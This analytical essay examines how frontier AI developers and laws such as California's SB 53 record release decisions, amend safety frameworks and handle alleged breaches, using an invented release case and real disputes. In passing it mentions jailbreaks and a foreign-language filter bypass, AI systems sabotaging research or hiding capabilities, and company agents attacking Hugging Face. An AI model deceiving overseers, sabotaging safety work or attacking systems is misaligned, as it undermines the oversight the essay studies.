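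Outsiders cannot fully check which side was right. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But the full record exists only in private copies, so how long the company keeps them matters a good deal.

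The report also contains the kind of admission that the rule about looking back is meant to produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been missing from those chats for eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded an assessment of its own safety that it had made in February.

### What the other frameworks require in writing

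OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that it borrowed the idea of paired capability and safeguards reports from Anthropic. It still used them after Anthropic had stopped. The Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must include observations that affect how to interpret the test results. The Safeguards Report should include "any notable limitations with the information provided". One such limitation might be that testers had attacked the model only in English.

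OpenAI can reuse an earlier Safeguards Report, so the main argument for releasing a model may be in a document about an older one. An investigator would then need a record of who decided that the argument still applied.

OpenAI does not require its leadership to document why it rejects the SAG's advice, but it has stricter rules for changes to its computer systems. For models at the High threshold, its security rules call for "comprehensive records of changes" to those systems, with formal approval beforehand and review by several people when the infrastructure is critical.

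The written justification that OpenAI promises in its separate framework for regulators partly makes up for this. It has to include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is valuable because OpenAI must state before the release what would prove it wrong. If OpenAI justified a release because nobody had found a universal jailbreak, finding one would reopen the question without any argument about whether it mattered.

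Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a model at a critical level to have a safety case that is "an assessable argument". If Google later makes a material change to a safety case, the governance function, which the framework does not name, must review it.

A good safety case lets readers challenge each step of the reasoning. But it is an argument for one conclusion, and Google does not require the best argument against that conclusion to accompany it. A safety case also can't show that anybody accepted it. Even if the model has been released, the two together don't show whether the governance function studied the case for a week or approved it without reading it.

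Microsoft does not require its executive officers to reply in writing to the recommendation they receive, and Amazon is not known to require its leaders to write down their reasons. It is unconfirmed whether xAI's framework requires a written determination that a model's risks are acceptable.

| Company | Main documents | Dissent | Reasons for the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, with internal criticism | Goes to the officers, the board and the trust | The report must explain whether benefits justify risks |
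| OpenAI | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, justification of the risks | The SAG's reasoning survives even if leadership rejects it | A justification, which need not answer the SAG |
| Google | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | Not promised | Not promised, beyond the safety case |
| Microsoft | Test results and recommendation | Not promised | Not promised, beyond the recommendation |
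| Amazon | Threshold report, safeguards plan and test results | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| xAI | Evaluations | No known requirement | No known requirement |

### What the law requires companies to write and keep

The EU Code of Practice requires more than most of the frameworks do. Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed, justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and set out the conditions under which that justification would fail. All the companies in the table have signed the relevant chapter, so xAI and Amazon must give the AI Office an explanation that their own frameworks may not require.

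The Code also requires signatories to keep documentation of a model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can prove they followed the Code. But they do not have to keep the material about these decisions in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company could therefore comply by keeping scattered messages and minutes, and assemble them into an account only after something had gone wrong.

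A Model Report can also go out of date. OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The second exception is practical, but a later investigator may want to know what the company believed about the old model during that month.

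California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The statute does not require the report to identify who approved the release or to mention any objections.

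A company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement preserves only information that was written down. If the chief executive rejects the safety team's advice, the statute still allows the company to publish a full transparency report without anyone having recorded why.

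### A specimen record for the test case

A decision record should be short enough to read in a few minutes, with the long technical reports attached. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long, and its table of contents lists the explanation of risks and benefits, the review of past decisions and the start of the appendices all on page 91. A first report had few earlier decisions to review, but the page an investigator would want most was still easy to miss.

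The following record is for an invented company that uses the two-sentence rule proposed earlier. Under that rule, the board's risk committee must confirm or reverse any release that the head of safety opposes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and question | Larch 3. Release to the public on 10 March as planned, or hold until 7 April? |
| Evidence | 3 March: 11 of 30 novices completed a harmless stand-in task with the model, against 2 of 30 without it. The model has crossed the biological threshold. 5 March: testers found a universal jailbreak, and engineers revised the filter. 7 March: a 200-hour retest found no other (test log 118). |
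| Known gaps | Testers attacked the filter only in English. No outside tester took part. |
| Recommendation | R. Amsel, head of safety, 8 March: hold for four weeks, test in other languages and bring in outside testers. |
| Dissent | T. Brandt, head of product, 8 March: two rival models already give similar help with weaker filters, so a delay would cost us customers and barely reduce the risk. |
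| Decision | M. Corrie, chief executive, 9 March: release on 10 March, with advanced biology answers for verified users only. |
| Reasons | The retest covered the only attack known to work. Verification will keep out most people who might look for another. I accept the language gap for four weeks while testing continues. |
| What would reverse the decision | Another universal jailbreak, in any language. The head of safety may then switch off advanced biology answers without asking anyone. |
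| Required steps | Threshold finding, 3 March. Retest, 7 March. Written safety advice, 8 March. Risk committee read the advice and confirmed the decision, 10 March, 08:40. Release, 10 March, 14:00. |

Suppose three weeks later someone bypasses the filter by writing in Burmese and obtains serious help with a weapon. If the dates in the record are accurate, nobody skipped a step. Corrie knew the testing covered only English, had a written recommendation to wait, and accepted the gap. The investigator can call that a bad judgement and also see that the risk committee shared it. The company might respond by changing who decides or requiring tests in several languages.

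Now suppose that test log 118 shows the retest began on 12 March, two days after the release. The harm is the same, but Corrie and the committee relied on a test that had not yet begun. The investigator would ask who entered the false date and why nobody checked the log. Replacing Corrie would do little to prevent a repetition, but a rule keeping the release system locked until the log is complete might prevent one.

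It is also possible that the committee met at 08:40 but received only Brandt's paper. Someone could then mark the step complete even though the directors never read the objection they were supposed to consider. To catch this, the company has to keep both a note that the committee met and the papers as the committee saw them.

Such a record can also clear people of blame. If the attacker had instead stolen the model's weights through a flaw in another company's software, Corrie's choice about the filter would not have contributed to the harm. A system card for Larch 3 could have been the same in all four cases.

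The people named in the record should not be the only ones who hold it. If the only copy were in Corrie's files, Corrie could rewrite the reasons after the attack. Giving a time-stamped copy to internal audit, which takes no part in the decision, would prevent that with very little effort.

### Would written records make people less candid?

The usual objection to a strict duty to record dissent is that everything in the specimen could become evidence in court. A lawyer for the victims would ask Corrie to read Amsel's advice aloud. Knowing this, Amsel might soften the advice or give it by telephone, and Corrie might prefer not to receive it in writing. On this view, the duty makes people stop speaking plainly, so the file contains no dissent and the company makes worse decisions.

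The worry is realistic. Publication also has drawbacks, such as the headline about 133 million contractor chats, which Anthropic could have avoided by disclosing less.

Without formal records, a court will still have other evidence. Employees will have sent emails and chat messages such as "they're shipping it anyway", often in haste and without giving the reasons on the other side. Witnesses will contradict one another about a telephone call. A chief executive who made a difficult decision carefully is better protected by a formal record that shows this care than by such evidence.

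Anthropic's experience is some evidence that written assessments can stay candid even when the company expects to publish them. Mowshowitz, who was initially sceptical of Risk Reports, concluded that Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to. But this is only one company's practice, and a critic can't know what the company left out.

The objection supports keeping records confidential more than it supports not keeping them. A company can hold the full record privately, show it to directors and regulators, and disclose in a published summary whether the decision-maker followed the safety team's recommendation. It can keep its lawyers' advice in a separate document, so the factual record doesn't also have to serve as a legal defence.

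Junior staff need more protection than executives because they have more to lose by putting an objection in writing. A company could let several researchers sign one objection, or let the head of safety submit it on their behalf. It could also ask every adviser, before each major release, for the best reason not to go ahead. Answering would then be a routine part of the job rather than an act of defiance, and a blank answer would require an explanation.

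## Checking who may change the rules or make an exception

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it before it applies. In the test case, the product head doesn't need to win the argument about safeguards if somebody raises the biological threshold on day six. The model would then fall below the threshold, and an auditor who compared the release with the framework in force on day seven would find nothing wrong.

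For a single model, an exception can have the same effect as a rule change while the rule stays in place. Developers need both powers, because a framework written for last year's models will contain mistakes, and some changes make the rules stricter. The main question is whether the people who want a release can also change or suspend the rule that delays it.

### Who approves a change

| Framework | Who reviews a change | Who approves it |
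|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The LTBT, as a consultant | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The SAG, which makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department oversees; the SSC and the Irish directors see material changes | Not named |
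| Google | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not named |
| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer | Not named |
| Amazon, Meta, xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic has the clearest rule on changing its policy. Dario Amodei must join in any proposal and the board votes on it, so changing the policy takes more people than approving an ordinary release under it. This protection is limited because Amodei also sits on the board and the trustees can't veto a change. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect.

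OpenAI decides on changes to its Preparedness Framework the same way it decides on releases. In both cases, the SAG advises and the chief executive or a designee decides, though leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. The person whom the framework constrains can therefore also amend it.

The legal department's role in OpenAI's other framework makes sense for a document written to satisfy regulators. Its lawyers should know what the statute requires, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a new biological threshold is too high.

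Google, Microsoft and Amazon all promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but this only indicates when changes might be made, not who can make them. Outsiders don't know who at xAI approved the June 2026 text that removed the published biological threshold.

At Anthropic, a product head who wanted a higher threshold by day six would need the support of Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, as well as a board vote. At OpenAI, persuading the chief executive could be enough, unless the board stepped in.

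A rule that never enters the framework has even less protection. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. The system samples every token a model produces and adds about 20% to the computing cost, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI introduced the requirement while it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which was quicker than waiting for a new version and made the rules stricter. But until OpenAI writes the requirement into a framework, it could drop the monitoring without following any amendment procedure.

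### California's 30-day rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

The duty to publish reasons makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but it doesn't require a company to wait before acting on the change. A company could raise its threshold on day six, release the model on day seven and publish its reasons 29 days later. The justification would still help a regulator or a journalist, but the safety team would already have lost its four weeks.

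The duty also applies only to the document that serves as the company's framework under the statute. At OpenAI that is the Frontier Governance Framework, which repeats the 30-day limit. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may fall outside the duty, although the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to it. Anthropic's RSP is also voluntary, but Anthropic promises to publish changes to it by the date they take effect, which is stricter than the law.

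Google's framework probably falls under the statute. Google lists six changes in version 3.1 but gives a purpose for only one, the stronger security it recommends against insiders and non-state attackers. It may have justified the others elsewhere. Readers need the reasons to judge whether a company corrected an error or relaxed a rule that had become inconvenient.

### Exceptions for what competitors do

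The product head's best argument in the test case may be that a rival already offers the same dangerous help. If so, a four-week delay loses the company customers and protects almost no one. But if every developer accepts this argument, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

A formal exception allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

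The exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are fairly demanding as written, but the last one is weakest when the rival has almost no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective. The condition about overall risk should be a stronger constraint, although the product head could argue that attackers will simply use the rival's model.

OpenAI says only that "we" make the confirmation. Under its general rules, the SAG would presumably assess the evidence and the chief executive or a designee would make the finding. OpenAI could also reach a similar result less visibly, because the SAG already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges the safeguards for any dangerous model. That ordinary comparison does not require a public acknowledgement.

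As part of its normal procedure for assessing misuse risk, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the extra risk from releasing its own is "likely low". The unnamed governance function that accepts the residual risk therefore also decides whether the comparison is sound. Google does not promise to disclose when a rival's weak safeguards affected the decision, or to stay more protective than that rival. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates can also weigh how much a model adds to what is already available.

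Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the claim that its models add little to the risk that others already create. If this claim plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. This is the strongest of the three arrangements, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the role was "major".

The chief executive and the RSO would probably make the finding by default, since they decide on the report and the RSO interprets the policy. They would be judging whether to give up their own authority. The rule concerns approval of a Risk Report, so it is unclear whether it applies when the officers use the same argument to release a model between reports.

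Anthropic has already written a better trigger for a different rule. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted", one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review, if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges that it is. If Anthropic used the same wording for marginal risk, the trustees could take over the decision when they thought the officers had relied too heavily on what rivals were doing.

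An appendix to the RSP instead commits Anthropic to more caution in certain competitive conditions. For example, if Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay as needed to match their safety.

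OpenAI needs firm evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, so uncertainty favours caution. Anthropic is free to continue under uncertainty, because these commitments to delay apply only when it has firm evidence. It concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. Its framework again names "we" as the party that makes the finding.

### May 2025: a narrower security standard eight days before a release

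On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of the RSP, which changed a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company's rules for protecting the weights of more dangerous models. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic made what it called a "minor revision", excluding both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". It therefore no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone, or against a less skilled one under a government's control.

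Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. For automated AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the AI system, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch those copies as it can a jailbreak. The company could still be right that such a theft was unlikely, but that is a judgement about probability, and an employee who wanted the release could easily find it convincing.

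The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic did not say whether it could have met the earlier wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether its defences against insiders fell short of the old standard on 22 May. If they did, the amendment turned what would have been a breach into compliance; otherwise, it made no difference to that release. The dates alone do not show that Anthropic narrowed the standard to make the release possible, because a company is also most likely to discover that a rule is badly written when it prepares to apply it for the first time.

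A waiting period would reduce the suspicion and have few drawbacks. Anthropic could apply any change that weakens a safeguard only to models whose final evaluations begin after the change is published. In an emergency, the board could waive the wait if it published its reasons before the release. The product head in the test case would then gain nothing from a new threshold on day six.

### February 2026: reports and goals in place of fixed conditions

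Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. It dropped the implied promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready and kept firm commitments mainly for protections that already existed, such as ASL-3. Anthropic moved more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop theft by a state, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

It replaced them with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap contains "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", which Anthropic distinguishes from hard commitments. Missing a goal does not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

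Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused, the least careful companies could end up in the lead. A second reason was that crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed it. The third was that Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI accept much of this but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's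 new ones. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

They first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company won't keep.

They also point out that the old promise was always conditional. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

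That exception makes the rewrite look more consequential. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to find that a particular rival was passing a threshold without adequate protection. Instead, it changed the rule in advance through the ordinary amendment procedure, which required no such finding. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race on, "has not yet arisen".

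Anthropic's models were already close to one of the thresholds it replaced, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In its 10 February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it found this ability increasingly hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk that its models would pursue goals of their own. Fourteen days after the report, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

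A complete rewrite takes far longer than two weeks, so the timing is weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic had also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. Still, the rewrite removed a duty shortly before it might have applied.

Anthropic revised the new threshold again in April and July. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. Revisions can fix such problems, but each one also gives a company another chance to make the threshold harder to meet.

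Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have added more commitments that do not depend on what its rivals do, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level. A board vote would take days rather than months, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave out this requirement.

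## Tracing who answered when a commitment was allegedly broken

A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. When a company does break a rule that is still in force, employees are usually the first to know, because outsiders see the finished model and little of what happened before its release. Suppose the model in the test case goes on sale on day seven without an approval that the framework required. Customers would not notice, but someone on the safety team would know by that afternoon. What happened next would depend on whom that person could tell, what the recipient was required to do, and how soon the news reached someone with power over management.

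### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive outside the RSO's control, but a director must receive any complaint about the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, document the report and its findings, and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including those that proved unfounded. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "may" tell the public as well as the board.

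The choice of recipient is the most useful part, because the RSO approves releases and would otherwise receive complaints about those approvals. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. If an employee thought the chief executive and the RSO had skipped a step together, the complaint could still go to a director because it would also concern the RSO. A complaint about the chief executive alone could go to the RSO or another executive, and the board might not hear of it until the quarterly update.

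The detailed policy behind these promises covers only breaches of the RSP, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Anthropic told staff that it handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. Research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use the channel too. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful because many reports of breaches presumably begin with uncertainty about the RSP's wording.

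The anonymous line's narrow scope could matter in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to have a channel for anonymous reports. In a July 2026 summary, Anthropic listed three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general concerns, and the anonymous line for violations of its commitments under the RSP. But Anthropic wrote a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. The summary doesn't make clear which channel would take an anonymous report that Anthropic had broken that framework.

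Anthropic limits its roughly annual outside review to procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that both officers approved a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have.

### Reporting a breach elsewhere

A reporting channel is much less useful if people who leave the company cannot speak. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing vested shares potentially worth millions of dollars, according to AIWI, and those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. The practice became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign.

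Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered for it himself. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that "this is on me" (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic now promises that no agreement with its staff will stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and that it will not keep any non-disparagement clause secret.

OpenAI and Microsoft also have reporting channels. But it is unconfirmed who currently receives reports about a frontier framework at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI, or whether any of these companies has a separate route for complaints about the executive who approves releases.

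### What SB 53 gives an employee

California's SB 53 sets minimum whistleblower protections that apply regardless of company policy. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the statute. The employee may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

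Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person need not receive the report.

If a dispute over retaliation reaches court, the employee need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and a company's appeal does not suspend that order.

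The statute defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes this definition as unclear because it could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Other employees have some protection because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of any legal violation, which now includes breaking a published framework.

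Contractors have neither protection. This is a significant gap because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack and evaluate their models. LawAI also points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. Luskin (2025) criticised the provisions soon after the governor signed them, but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace.

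In the test case, a safety team member who believed the company had skipped a required approval could go to the attorney general on day seven. The internal channel would be slower, since the first update might arrive a month after the release and directors might not see the report for three months.

How well the law protects that person depends partly on how clearly the company wrote its framework. If the framework requires the RSO's approval and the RSO did not give it, the employee has an obvious reason to believe that the company broke its commitment. But if it requires approval from an "appropriate governance function", the employee may not know who belongs to that function or whether it approved the model. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the commitment was broken, even if that belief is mistaken, but vague wording makes reasonable cause harder to show. The employee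 could instead report the danger itself, but would then have to connect the release to a possible incident large enough to count as catastrophic under the statute.

### GPT-4 in Bing, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one would trigger a review before its first release or downstream deployment. It listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

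Some people in India apparently used GPT-4 before that review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker report that Microsoft tested the model there through its Bing search engine in 2022 without the board's clearance. According to the summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership when it went ahead. Both claims could be true if the advice came from OpenAI staff below the leadership.

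Formally, Microsoft needed the joint board's clearance because it ran Bing. OpenAI's directors oversaw their company's part in the arrangement, but one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test by chance. According to the New Yorker passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

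Microsoft's public answers changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This may well have been accurate about 2020, but it did not establish which model people were using two years later. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met the chatbot's erratic "Sydney" persona months before it became notorious in the United States. Frank Shaw, another spokesman, later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. The date of that confirmation is uncertain, but it came long after the tests.

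Whether either company changed the review process as a result is unconfirmed. The episode damaged the directors' trust in Altman, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* called it one of the red flags behind his dismissal in 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a similar episode in which Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, and the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

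The investigation that followed Altman's dismissal could have produced an authoritative account of all this. It produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best reason to care about the Indian test when she testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company. Although she didn't think the model posed a huge risk, she thought OpenAI needed strong precedents so that people would already be following its safety procedures reliably when a dangerous model came along. A skipped review is also easiest to admit when the model is fairly harmless, yet neither company voluntarily disclosed this one.

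At the trial, Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission about India because it came from an opposing lawyer, who put it to an expert witness as an assumption.

### Anthropic's own list, 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements. One concerned the disputed placeholder tasks, and outsiders had not known about the other three.

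The first RSP required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The policy also required a safety margin wide enough that a model trained with six times as much computing power would not pass a threshold unnoticed. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show this margin and relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

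Sam McCandlish was the RSO that year, but Anthropic wrote its account as "we" and did not attribute any of the four lapses to him or anyone else. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic mostly responded by changing the rules. It doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the ambiguous passage on test tasks and revised the policy to reflect that it couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence. The missing techniques were the only issue it addressed mainly by changing its practice, as staff began to track such gaps systematically.

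Each change has a sensible explanation. Anthropic said the three extra days had allowed better tests, and a rule shouldn't encourage hurried testing. But when a company discovers a breach and then relaxes the requirement, the company itself has decided both that the lapse was harmless and that the rule was at fault. An outside reviewer could have checked the first judgement. The annual review in the current policy would probably catch a late evaluation but might miss a weak one, because it covers only procedure.

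### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google promised publicly, in voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and again at Seoul, to be open about the safety of its most capable models. Neither commitment set a deadline in days. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short summary of the model and its testing, about three weeks later.

Google had not publicly assigned anyone the duty of publishing the report before releasing the model. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by saying that Google regarded the release as experimental and had already tested the model for safety. In August, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company said it was keeping them.

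The dispute was over whether an "experimental" release counts as a release. If it does, Google gave people a powerful model with no published safety account. If it doesn't, the report was on time, and a company could postpone any report by keeping the label on the product. Google's framework now requires approval before external releases of dangerous models, but this doesn't prevent such delays, because Google could approve a release without publishing anything.

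In the test case, the head of product has the most reason of any executive to want the model released. When Google had to explain a missing safety report, its spokesperson held the equivalent post.

### xAI's deadline and Grok 4, 2025

xAI had promised to finish its draft framework within three months, and took six. In July 2025, after the deadline had passed, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies objected in public. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release.

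The missed deadline is the easier of the two allegations to prove. It is a plain breach, because the promise contained a date. The release of Grok 4 is harder to call a breach of the framework, because only the draft existed in July and it covered only future models not yet in development. Critics had to rely on the Seoul commitments and on what other developers normally do.

xAI had said only that it intended to designate risk owners, so no executive was responsible on paper for either promise. It is unconfirmed whether anyone at the company explained the missed deadline. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser, gave the reply about Grok 4, saying that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He was well placed to know this, but no published document gave him power over the release.

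Musk, who ran xAI, may not have followed the matter closely. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted at the 2026 trial that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. He may have known the documents by another name, but an investigator would have needed more evidence to conclude that he had considered the safety report.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026

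OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

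The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' commitments, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework calls for protections against misalignment in models with High cybersecurity capability, where misalignment means that a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before the release.

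OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. It said that the extra protections apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card.

This defence concerns both what the rule means and what the model can do. On the model's abilities, OpenAI cited tests and the judgement of internal experts, "including from our Safety Advisory Group", whose conclusions are rarely made public. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that the finding was hard to believe because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks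 of autonomous work.

OpenAI did not cite the SAG on how to read the rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This criticism is stronger because it holds whichever reading is right. A clarification published with the model looks like an interpretation chosen to fit the model, even if staff had understood the rule that way for a year.

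Formally, the chief executive or a designee made the release decision, with the SAG's advice. An unnamed spokesperson answered the allegation. Altman had announced the High rating under his own name, but whoever decided that the rating did not trigger the extra protections has not been identified. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Version 2 of the framework probably still applied in December, so the disputed sentence was apparently still in force ten months after the dispute.

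The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as part of a pattern in which companies set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reported that critics raised a similar question about another threshold after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

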